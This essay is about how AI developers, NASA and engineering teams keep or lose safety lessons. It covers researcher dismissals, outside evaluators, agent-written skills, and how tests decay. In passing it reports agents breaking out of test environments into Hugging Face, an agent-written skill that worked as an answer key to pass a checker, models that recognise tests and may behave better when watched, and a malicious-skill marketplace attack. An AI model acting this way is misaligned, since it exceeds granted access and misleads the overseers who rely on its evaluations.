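Informal conversation avoids many of these barriers, but at OpenAI it became a reason for dismissal. Around the beginning of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had been trying to keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, readable to people. Korbak and Balesni were experts on the subject before OpenAI hired them. In 2025 they had led a paper on it whose co-authors included Wang and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

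During the summer of 2026, some AI company staff discussed new designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. According to The Wall Street Journal, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this. Balesni posted it in an internal channel at OpenAI and helped write a similar one. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began to investigate the leak.

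OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to Greenblatt. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a thorough investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

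The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and that the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak was on the team that OpenAI had chosen to work with METR on the Hugging Face attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak said talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

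Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

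An outsider can't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled, and may be unable to without revealing that information. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. They don't prove a leak, but they make it harder to prove there was none. A company with an unreleased design worth billions has a legitimate interest in knowing what its staff tell outsiders. The researchers also have good reason to complain if OpenAI permitted the conversations and then treated them as misconduct.

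How other staff react depends less on who is right than on what they believe could happen to them. Korbak says that colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He is not neutral, but some of them have probably become more careful. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors, which would also serve OpenAI's interests. Employees who know which channel to use and what they may say in it have less reason to use an app that deletes the conversation, and the company gets a record that a successor can read.

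### What METR may see and say

Companies have started to give outside evaluators access, which lets knowledge lawfully pass to people outside the company. Shortly before the dismissals became public, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. It told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, such as model architectures, that it considered especially likely to leak.

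OpenAI ran a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers examined its safety systems from inside the company. According to METR, OpenAI redacted part of what the evaluators were able to share. The earlier inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had also been limited. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

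These arrangements could greatly help the field retain knowledge. An evaluator who has worked inside two developers can recognise at the second a failure she saw at the first, and she will still be there when either company dissolves another team. She can also question employees while they remember the answers, as the Glasgow physicists could question Chekhov.

But the exclusions cover much of what the three researchers were worried about. A new architecture might make a model's reasoning much harder to read, and METR's staff at Anthropic may not be told about it in advance. They could still notice the change once they had the model's transcripts, if those had become shorter or harder to follow. By then the company would have paid for the training and would be reluctant to give the model up.

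Redaction creates a different problem, because other developers can't use what METR learns but may not publish. METR's own staff can use it to plan their next test, so two organisations hold the knowledge instead of one. But METR's employees also leave, and few people are involved. Greenblatt, for example, was at Redwood when he wrote his proposal, METR contracted him to read OpenAI's logs, and it has since hired him.

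### Expertise that stays in the company's AI tools

An employer may still use some of an employee's knowledge after she leaves. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, describe how AI assistants absorb their users' professional judgement through their prompts, chosen examples and corrections. The employer or a software supplier usually controls the assistant, so the employee keeps her skills but loses the prompts and examples in which she had put them into words.

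Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 customer support workers whose company gave them an assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful staff. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices gained most. The successful workers had in effect trained their colleagues without meeting them, which is what an organisation worried about its memory wants.

Ekelhart and colleagues follow a single correction through such a system. In an AI safety version of their example, a tester might see that an assistant has passed a flattering reply and change the grade to a fail. How the company handles the correction determines what she can later take with her or have removed.

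| What the company does | Can it tell whose judgement it was? | Can it remove her contribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the correction into logs and a search index | Usually | Yes, if it knows where all the copies are |
| Summarises it or merges it with other people's notes | Sometimes | With difficulty, once the sources are mixed |
| Trains a grading model on it | Only roughly | Hardly, without retraining the model |
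| Uses the grading model to train a successor | Very rarely, without records of every step | Deleting the original may have no effect |

A rule that covers one stage of data handling may have little effect on the next. If a company deletes a tester's logs after 90 days but trained a model on them in the second week, the tester's judgement remains in the model.

Ekelhart and colleagues leave the question of whether the tester owns it to contracts, regulators and courts. The company paid for her time and the computers, her colleagues and clients contributed too, and some of the material is confidential. They propose three measures so that any decision can be carried out. The company would record who contributed each item, and for what purpose, when it enters the system. It would keep transferable lessons separate from confidential details. It would also have an exit procedure that lists a departing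 employee's contributions and exports, deletes or keeps each one as agreed. They say that current products do only parts of this.

Existing law does little to help the employee. The European Union's data protection rules let people take personal data they provided, but not data that a system has inferred or derived from it. The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems as a whole, but doesn't require companies to track individual contributors.

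Employers have their own reasons to settle the question early. Workers who expect an assistant to weaken their position may stop teaching it, or use a private one that the company can't see. A safety team would then lose their knowledge while they still worked there. A record of who contributed what would also help successors. They could see that a strange grading rule came from someone who had worked on the GPT-4o update, and perhaps ask her about it.

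Unlike in an ordinary dispute between worker and employer, other people benefit if the tester can use her methods at METR or at a rival. A developer could let her take general lessons with her, such as to test whether a model flatters people more after they have quit a job. It has good reason to withhold the prompts that get past its safeguards, which could hurt people if they leaked, and the real users' conversations from which she learned the lesson. Ekelhart and colleagues suggest storing each lesson and the case behind it as two linked records, so that the lesson can be shared without the case, but they leave open whether software can separate them reliably.

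## Whether recorded lessons are used

A company can keep every record its safety staff wrote and still repeat an old failure because nobody read the right one in time. NASA, the American space agency, is a good place to check how often this happens. It has kept a lessons database since the mid-1990s and told its managers to use it, and auditors have twice asked them whether they did.

### Two audits of NASA's lessons database

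In 1999 NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars in less than three months. The Mars Climate Orbiter burned up because its navigation software mixed English and metric units. The Mars Polar Lander probably switched off its engines too early after a false signal that it had touched down. Its designers had left out the equipment for sending data to Earth during the descent, so investigators could identify only a probable cause.

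GAO's *NASA* (2002) treated the missing equipment as an ignored lesson. NASA had already learned from the failed Mars Observer mission of 1992 that collecting such data at critical moments was important. The data would not have saved the lander but would have helped whoever designed the next one. NASA accepted GAO's recommendations but said it might not agree that unused lessons had contributed to the Mars failures.

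The auditors surveyed all of NASA's programme and project managers and first published the answers in *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001). Ten years later, NASA's own inspector general questioned the managers of recent flight projects for *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012).

| | GAO, survey of 2001 | NASA Office of Inspector General, audit of 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
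| Who answered | 115 of 192 managers | Managers of 28 of the 32 projects launched from January 2005 to May 2011 |
| Awareness | 27% had not known that the database existed | 10 of 28 knew of the rule that they must contribute lessons |
| Contributions | 23% had submitted a lesson in the past two years | 12 of 28 had contributed |
| Usefulness | 58% said they could not get the right lesson at the right time | 16 of 28 had used the database, and 6 of them found it useful |

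The two surveys used different questions and had different respondents, so they can't show whether use of the database rose or fell. But in both, most managers seem to have gained little from it.

In 2001 the database held more than 900 lessons, and nobody checked whether a lesson was still relevant after it was added. One official said that reviewing them took about two weeks, or roughly 90 lessons per working day. Other managers said that they had no time, or that admitting a mistake would damage their careers. In the second audit, managers called the database outdated and hard to use, and some thought their projects were too unusual to learn from anyone else's. One said he or she had found nothing useful in it, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box".

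After the first audit, NASA improved the search function, accepted lessons in more formats, and in 2005 opened a website that brought its sources of knowledge together. But it never finished its strategic plan for managing knowledge, and in 2007 it weakened its rules. Managers had been required to contribute lessons throughout a project, but now had to do so only at the end. A project can run for years under several managers, so whoever learned an early lesson may have left by then. One manager pointed out that nobody funds this work and that teams break up soon after a launch.

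More funding did not guarantee more lessons. Between 2008 and 2010, NASA's headquarters gave its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) $70,000 for lessons-learned work, and JPL contributed 35 lessons. The Glenn Research Center got about $470,000 and contributed five. The contrast is less extreme than it looks, because Glenn's money also paid for activities across the agency and JPL added some funds of its own. Only these two centres followed the official process in full, so following it didn't guarantee many lessons either.

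Although the database was little used, NASA's managers said in 2001 that they did learn from past projects, mostly through project reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues. When GAO asked how NASA could improve, mentoring was their first choice. One manager told the inspector general that the team had applied its lessons directly to the next satellite in the series. These methods seem to work within a project but not between distant ones, which is the gap the database was supposed to fill. In 2001 about 90% of managers considered themselves very knowledgeable about the lessons of their own programme, but none said so about programmes at other centres.

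NASA responded to the second audit by promising to appoint a chief knowledge officer. A year later NASA (2013) published an assessment by Ed Hoffman, who directed its academy for project leaders. By then every centre had a knowledge officer or someone with a similar role. Hoffman thought the agency had made real progress but wrote, "We are not there yet." Half the workforce was eligible to retire, and younger staff had had fewer chances to get hands-on experience than earlier generations. In 2021 a working group studied how to keep knowledge when employees leave, and NASA now publishes guides based on its recommendations. PMI's *NASA's PMO* presents the agency's whole history of reform as painful but successful. The officers and guides show that NASA has made an effort, but it would take another survey of managers to show that they now use more of one another's lessons.

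### Challenger and Columbia

The lessons of NASA's first space shuttle disaster were well known. In January 1986, Challenger broke apart soon after launch because rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather. In February 2003, after 87 more missions, Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing. Each accident killed all seven people on board.

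NASA knew about damage to the O-rings for years before it lost Challenger in 1986, and about foam hitting the shuttle for years before it lost Columbia in 2003, but it kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the agency had tolerated the foam problem "without sufficient engineering justification" and that the safety staff, whose job was to provide checks and balances, had stayed silent. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*, NASA's managers had let the lessons of Challenger come "undone over time".

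*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal. The concept comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote most of the board's chapter on the parallels between the two accidents. Records of near misses can contribute to this process. Each time a shuttle landed safely after a foam strike, NASA had one more case on file in which nothing terrible had happened. An AI company could make the same mistake if its agents kept slipping out of a test environment without doing any damage. To avoid it, the company has to record how close each event came to disaster and what prevented it.

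After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joints that had leaked, and the seals never destroyed another shuttle. But the broader lesson, about listening to engineers and resisting schedule pressure, faded. The board blamed this on that same pressure, years of tight budgets and the agency's culture. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board as saying that the culture had "as much to do with this accident as the foam". A better database would not have changed any of these causes. But the board was looking for causes after it knew the outcome, and two accidents can't show how many others NASA avoided by remembering Challenger.

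Some of the same problems seem to have returned. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule temporarily lost the ability to manoeuvre as it brought astronauts to the International Space Station. They were unharmed. In February 2026 NASA put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, which according to Michigan Public (2026) also includes Challenger and Columbia. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* quotes NASA's reasons: the loss of control, the cost, and the potential for something much worse.

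Scientific American reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) saw many of the problems he and two colleagues had found when they studied Columbia, where experts had struggled to voice dissent and share bad news. But investigators had not yet found the root cause of the thruster failures, so it is too early to say how much of the trouble NASA could have avoided by applying what it learned from Columbia.

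### Ten engineers at a space research centre

Neither audit looked closely at how a lesson gets lost inside a single team. Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research centre for *Learning From Software Failures* (2025). All ten said they had no formal process for reflecting on failures, and all had seen the same kinds of failure recur. The researchers had expected to find good practice because the department supports about 15 space missions.

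Six of the ten said that people often joined and left, and that those who left took knowledge of past failures with them. One engineer had recently arrived when her senior colleague left, and she said "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds". Another asked how anyone could train a team that changes every six months.

But much of the knowledge was hard to find even when somebody had written it down. Engineers kept notes in GitLab (a website for managing code), a wiki, a team chat channel, meeting minutes and scientific papers. One engineer didn't know which of these to look in, and another complained that the wiki had many pages and a bad search function. A third said, "If no one gives you the link, usually you cannot find it." Half the engineers said they applied old lessons only when they happened to remember a similar problem or knew where to look.

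The alternative was to ask the most experienced engineer, whom all the others named as the person to go to. This engineer recalled a project manager phoning in tears because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognised the fault immediately because the fix was already three months old. The fix hadn't reached the people who needed it, even though nobody had left or forgotten it. The department developed a new test process as a result.

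The same engineer recommended two questionnaires, one for discussing a failure and one for applying past lessons to a new design. No other interviewee mentioned them, and the engineer admitted people didn't use them and couldn't be made to. Several colleagues thought coding standards and tests were enough to prevent old failures from recurring. The organisation's software guideline was 150 to 200 pages long, and one engineer said people did not consult it often.

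One written lesson did work. After a problem came back, the team wrote a short guideline on what to do and avoid. People who joined later followed it, and the problem did not return. The guideline covered one problem, and newcomers got it as they began the work it applied to.

All ten engineers said they lacked time for anything more systematic, and one predicted that a regular meeting for reflection would make everyone hate whoever proposed it. Some also admitted they were wasting time solving the same problems again. Hardware teams elsewhere at the centre reportedly kept a list of typical faults, because a mistake in hardware costs more to correct. By that logic, an AI developer that can change a model in a day will feel little pressure to record why the change was needed.

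Two of the study's ten interviewees were co-authors who had also suggested whom to interview, though they took no part in analysing the answers. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues relied on engineers' memories and did not count repeated failures, so they can't say how many were due to turnover and how many to poor search or lack of time. Five earlier interviews at organisations in industries such as defence, healthcare and car-making produced similar complaints, which makes it less likely that this department was unusual.

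### AI developers and past incidents

OpenAI's 2025 account of its checks on new models doesn't mention looking up what had gone wrong at other companies. This is only weak evidence that staff don't do it, because they may do it informally, much as NASA's managers learned from conversations. A developer could easily settle the question by listing in each system card the past incidents it tested the model for.

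Kumar and colleagues, who created the Agent Incident Registry, say they use its documented incidents as starting points for test scenarios in which they attack an agent to find its weaknesses. But people who build a database have a strong reason to use it, so this doesn't show that a busy launch team at another company would.

A team that did consult the registry would learn more from reading individual cases than from counting them. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm, but excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the figure to 40%. A manager who used such percentages to choose tests would be basing the choice partly on which researchers publish the most.

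The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents reached real systems during tests or training could show whether companies fail to use recorded lessons, but only where one incident happened after an earlier one became known. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had a series of cybersecurity incidents with its models. If two companies have similar incidents in the spring and disclose them in the summer, the second incident is not evidence of a failure to learn from the first, because neither company could have known about the other's.

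OpenAI had its own earlier warning. Its o1 system card describes a hacking exercise in which a model got the answer through a badly configured system. That was much less serious than breaking into another company, but an investigator could still ask whether the people who designed the 2026 tests had read the card, and whether anyone had been responsible for acting on it.

OpenAI's further incident on 20 September 2026 is a fairer test, because by then the Hugging Face attack was public and people at the company had studied it closely. Knowing about one failure was evidently not enough to prevent another, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the lesson. The agent may have exploited a different weakness, or the company may have known what to fix and not finished fixing it. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know what changes OpenAI had decided on after the July attack and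 which were in place on 20 September.

### When people do use records

GAO also looked at organisations that seemed to manage knowledge better than NASA. At Ford, new suggestions appeared whenever a manager opened the company's database of good practices. The US Department of Energy sent staff automatic emails about important lessons. NASA left its managers to search for lessons they might not know existed.

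Ford's managers also had a reason to consult the database, since it offered ways to meet the 5% productivity increase required of each plant every year. Safety lessons rarely offer such an obvious reward, because a manager who prevents an accident usually can't tell that it would have happened. An AI company may have to create demand for these lessons itself, for instance by starting the launch review with the few past failures most relevant to the new model. NASA's managers learned more from reviews than from their database, so a review is a sensible place to bring up old lessons. A regression test goes further because it applies a lesson even if nobody remembers to raise it.

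Somebody also has to be responsible for the records. At each Ford plant, a production engineer received new practices and sent in the plant's own, and the Department of Energy had a coordinator at each site. In 2001 the administrator of NASA's database had several other duties and did little more than keep it running. The senior engineer at the space research centre had good questionnaires but no power to make anyone fill them in. The person responsible for the records at an AI company would need time for the job and some authority over the launch process.

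Removing lessons may be an owner's least popular task. NASA kept every lesson indefinitely, which is one reason its managers had to dig through so many irrelevant ones. At Ford, experts checked the practices for accuracy, and managers trusted them. Sidhu and colleagues describe a related problem at AI companies, where automatic monitors can produce so many alerts that staff spend much of their time sorting real incidents from false alarms. They also point out that categories go out of date. If a system for classifying AI failures by technology was designed before the transformer, which underlies today's language models, it would now put most incidents under "other".

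This evidence is weaker than the evidence of NASA's problems. GAO chose organisations with a reputation for sharing knowledge and relied largely on their managers' accounts and their own documents. It didn't compare them with similar organisations that lacked these practices, so it can't show how much the emails or the coordinators contributed. Still, the practices are cheap and directly address the complaints of NASA's managers.

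Pruning is also risky, because a lesson can look obsolete until someone needs it. The lesson about sending data back to Earth was about seven years old when NASA lost the Polar Lander, so an owner who deleted lessons after five years would already have removed it. It would be safer to move old lessons from the list people see before a launch to an archive.

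## Whether tests and tools can carry expert judgement

If a lesson is written as a test that runs automatically, or as a skill that an AI agent loads, nobody has to look it up. This would spare safety teams the trouble NASA's managers had with their database. But engineers first have to put the expert's judgement into the software, and the software has to stay correct after the expert leaves. Computer scientists made their first big attempt at this half a century ago.

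### Expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. An engineer interviewed the specialist, went through real cases with them, wrote their reasoning down as rules and tried the program on new cases. Whenever the program got a case wrong, the specialist explained what it had missed and the engineer changed the rules.

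MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, used about 500 such rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a test published in 1979, eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had recommended them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for each of five Stanford specialists. So rules could capture a good deal of expert judgement about a narrow problem, though no hospital adopted MYCIN for routine care.

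Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the work on expert systems at Stanford, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building them. A computer could apply a specialist's rules in seconds, but getting those rules from the specialist took months, and specialists often couldn't say how they had reached a conclusion.

The rules also left out reasons. William Clancey, who tried to teach medical students with MYCIN, found that it had a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight but no record that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule to save a child's life. Trevor Kletz also worried that the reasons for safety rules in chemical plants would be lost.

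Language models remove part of the bottleneck because an agent can follow an expert's advice in ordinary prose, without anyone translating it into formal rules. Researchers have begun to test how much such advice helps and whether an expert has to write it.

### Skills written by people and by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, such as finding which rivers are likely to flood or analysing a hedge fund's filings. The agents attempted every task three times without help and three times with a skill that people had written and reviewed, and a program checked each answer.

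For three combinations of model and software, the researchers also had the agents write their own skills. One session read the task and wrote the skill without solving the task. A second session of the same model then tried to solve it using only what the first had written.

| Model and software | Success with no skill | With a skill the agent wrote | With a skill people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
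| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills written by people raised success by 18 to 25 percentage points, while skills written by the agents lowered it by 8 to 12. An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, found that agent-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points on average. That version used older models and a different procedure, in which the agent was told to write down what it knew before starting, so the larger drop doesn't show that agents have become worse at writing notes.

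On the flood task, agents without a skill improvised a statistical method and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the method American government hydrologists use and explained how to run it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. Any hydrologist could have told them this in a sentence, and much of what the skills supplied was similar. Harry Collins calls such knowledge relational.

The benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary company, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and chose skills from the best quarter of those available. Even with this selection, skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases they examined, the skill often prescribed an elaborate procedure when a simple one would have worked, or a tool that the agent couldn't repair when it broke.

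Short skills also did better than long ones. Skills in the longest category added only 0.7 points, though that category covered just five tasks. The engineers at the space research centre found the same with their guidelines.

The skills that the agents wrote for themselves failed for several reasons. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the second session never opened the notes, so bad advice explains only part of the loss. In one Claude Code run, the agent used up the attempt writing the skill and never started the task.

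### Notes that agents test before keeping

Agents do much better if they can test their advice and revise it. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for this. One agent studies the record of a failed attempt, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the advice, called a skill. It then tests the new version and sends it to a separate reviewer. It can try up to four versions for each task. The researchers also had the agent use this procedure to improve the written instructions it follows for all this.

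On 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, agents succeeded 60.7% of the time with the resulting skills, 56.4% with skills written by people and 45.5% with no skills. Skills that the same model wrote without testing them scored 42.9%, again worse than having no skills. The comparison suggests that the agents in SkillsBench mostly lacked feedback. Unlike untested notes, an expert's advice has usually been shaped by many failures before anyone writes it down.

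The lead over people's skills is between three and four tasks out of 83, and it varied by field. In mathematics, the agent's skills scored 92% and people's skills 40%, but people's skills stayed ahead in cybersecurity, science and finance. People's lead in each of those three fields was little more than one task. With between five and 14 tasks per field, there are too few to conclude that human experts have a lasting advantage in cybersecurity or have lost it in mathematics.

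*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev et al., 2026) tested 22 skills on 382 office and engineering tasks and found a smaller gap between human and machine authors. Versions drafted by a language model often did better than versions adapted from skills that people had published. The model's drafts were general reference guides, whereas an agent in SkillsBench wrote for a task it had just seen. A skill's quality may depend less on whether a person or a model wrote it than on what the author knew at the time and whether anyone checked the result.

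*Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of turning software and long documents into skills. With four of the five, agents did slightly worse on average across 187 tasks than they did with no skill.

### Whether a lesson survives a change of task

A safety team wants its notes to help with new failures as well as past ones. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills learned on some tasks help with others, using 30 families of six related tasks. An agent worked through three tasks in a family and received detailed feedback, which a model used to write or revise a skill. The researchers then froze the skills and gave the agent the other three tasks, which were harder. One hid the familiar problem inside a broader request, one included a tempting shortcut, and one required several skills at once.

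Agents often improved on the tasks they had learned from but not on new ones. With skills drawn from its own experience, Claude Opus 4.6 did 10 points better when it repeated the old tasks, but its success rate on new tasks fell from 37.8% to 32.2%. Across ten models, revising skills only after failures lowered success on new tasks by 2.6 points on average. Revising them after every attempt raised it by 0.4 points, which hardly justifies the extra revision.

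Giving the agent a condensed record of its earlier attempts, without extracting a lesson, often worked better. Average success on the new tasks was 37.6% with this record, against about 35% with no memory. A person or program summarising an episode has to guess which details will matter later, and the skills seem to have left out some that did. A safety team should therefore keep the transcripts behind each lesson, so that a successor can go back to them when the lesson doesn't fit.

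A lesson learned in one job can also hurt performance in another. Belikova and colleagues refined a skill for handling PDF files separately on project managers' tasks and data scientists' tasks. Each version improved results for its own group, but swapping them lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers wanted summaries and data scientists wanted data, so advice that suited one group hindered the other. Notes that a red team writes for itself might similarly mislead the people who train the model.

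Experience with several models seems to help. Skills drawn from the work of many models scored 73.1% in tests across models, while those drawn from a single model scored between 36% and 59.4%. If this holds for safety testing, an evaluator such as METR, which sees several companies' models, may be able to write more durable advice than any one of those companies can.

### How far these tasks resemble safety work

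All these studies used tasks whose answers software could mostly check. Some safety work is like this. A newcomer could use a skill to set up an evaluation, find a broken tool in the logs or calculate a margin of error, and a program could check that they had done it properly. The gains in SkillsBench are a reasonable guide to how much a good skill might help with such work.

Tests for hacking ability come closer to what safety evaluators do. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 attempts at hacking challenges and found that success was 8.9 points higher with the fullest documentation, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.71). In one challenge, a lesson from earlier sessions led the agent towards a technique that didn't suit the problem. The researchers offer this only as an illustration because they had just three attempts per condition.

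No program can check whether a chatbot's warmth has become flattery until somebody has decided what counts as flattery, and that decision is most of the expert's contribution. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where software can score the result reliably. Anthropic's automated researchers had the same limit. An agent could use a team's grading guidance to produce an excellent skill for spotting the flattery that the guidance describes, and still miss a kind that nobody had thought of.

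Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that no release test measured and nobody had asked about. The skill studies measured how well an agent does what it is asked to do, so none of them tested whether an agent could notice a problem like that.

### How a stored test goes out of date

A test can also stop measuring what its author intended. It still runs and produces a score, so the people who rely on it may not notice.

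The simplest cause is saturation, when models become so good that a test no longer separates them. METR measures a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. By then at least one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached that level. A saturated test of a dangerous ability can show that a model has passed a certain point but not by how much, and a company needs to know how much when choosing safeguards.

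Developers aim for a perfect score on a regression test, but a perfect score can mean either that they have fixed the fault or that the test has become too easy. The test's owner has to write harder prompts to find out which.

Leakage happens when test questions get into a model's training data. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of conversations, and the company won't launch it if the rate is above 3%. If training on leaked questions has taught the model to answer 60% of the test's prompts without flattery, and it behaves as usual on the rest, the measured rate falls to 2% (0.05 × 0.4). The model then passes the test even though it still flatters users in 5% of conversations.

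The tasks in the 187-task collection were checked for prior knowledge by having a strong model attempt each one without the documents it was supposed to need. Any task that the model passed at least 20% of the time was reworked. That check doesn't suit a test of behaviour, which has no documents to take away. A safety team could instead write new prompts for the same fault and compare the scores. If the model does much better on the old prompts than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably learned the test.

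Some tests are wrong from the start. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that human programmers screened for OpenAI in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

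OpenAI chose problems that looked suspicious, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were faulty after experts had approved them. These faults were hard to notice while models were failing most problems anyway. A check that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is, which is particularly dangerous when the task measures hacking or work with pathogens.

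The last cause, which had no equivalent in MYCIN's day, is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit contained remarks suggesting the model had recognised a test. The true share may have been higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Newer models may also be better at recognising tests, and each published test gives them another example to learn from.

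Experts can slow all this down by replacing some of the prompts before each launch, reading a sample of the passes and failures by hand, and rerunning the test on the faulty model that inspired it. If the April 2025 version of GPT-4o now passes, something has gone wrong with the scoring. But these checks take time from the people whose knowledge the test was supposed to replace. A company that builds a large set of tests and then lets its experienced evaluators go will keep getting scores but gradually lose the ability to tell which ones are meaningful.

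### How notes written by agents can spoil a record

Agents can write notes far faster than people can check them. Suppose a safety team's agents produce 50 notes a week and one in ten is wrong. After a year the team has 2,600 notes, including 260 wrong ones. At 15 minutes per note, checking them all would take a colleague 650 hours, or about four months of full-time work. The wrong notes will be hard to pick out because language models write fluently even when they are wrong.

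One SkillsBench task was to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The scan file didn't give its units. An agent wrote a skill warning of a "critical gotcha", that the measurements were in millimetres, and supplied a script to convert them. Both later attempts ran the script without question and got a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000, though they did everything else correctly. The human-written skill for the task warned against making this assumption.

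Ten days after those runs, however, the maintainers changed the checking program to accept answers based on millimetres too. The agent's assumption was evidently more defensible than the original score suggested. The agent was still wrong to record a guess as a fact, but the maintainers had also treated an ambiguous question as if it had one answer. A colleague who knew where the scan had come from could have corrected both mistakes.

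A note can also raise scores without teaching anything. In another task, an agent wrote its skill with access to the setting where later attempts would be made. The skill named the exact faults and listed the items the checking program would look for. Attempts with this skill always passed, while attempts with the human-written skill always failed. Li and colleagues call the agent's skill an answer key for one particular case. A safety team that chose which notes to keep by how much they raised scores would have kept it.

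Errors can then multiply. If one agent writes a wrong note, a second may follow it and record the result as further evidence, and a third then finds two notes that agree. People spread errors too, such as the TEA laser builders' belief that electrodes had to be precise, but the builders had to visit or telephone each other to pass it on. Agents with a shared record could spread a similar belief in an afternoon.

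Lei and colleagues required agents to add an extra file, such as a script or a reference document, with every revision. The skill collections grew, but success on new tasks mostly did not improve. For Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate fell from 35.6% with no skills to 27.8% under this requirement.

Some people write bad notes deliberately. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a large public marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency. An AI company that lets its agents load outsiders' skills could suffer similar thefts, which would do much more harm than a poor test result.

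### Checking a lesson before others rely on it

Researchers have proposed several ways of keeping such notes out. Tao and colleagues send every revised skill to a reviewer that sees the old and new versions, the reason for the change, and the evidence, but not the author's deliberations. The reviewer rejects a revision that changes nothing important, that the agent never loaded, or that nobody could use as written. The agent also learned to judge its own work more strictly. It counts a fault as fixed only if a new attempt gets further, not if a skill merely mentions the fault.

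Independent review is useful, but a reviewer that runs on the same model as the author may make the same mistake about millimetres. A person should check the underlying claim in any note that affects a launch decision. A team with thousands of notes could limit these checks to the few that agents load most often.

Belikova and colleagues treat skills more like software. Their system keeps every version of a skill, along with the record of attempts that led to it, and releases a revision for general use only after testing. If a revision turns out to be harmful, the team can go back to the previous version and trace where the fault came in.

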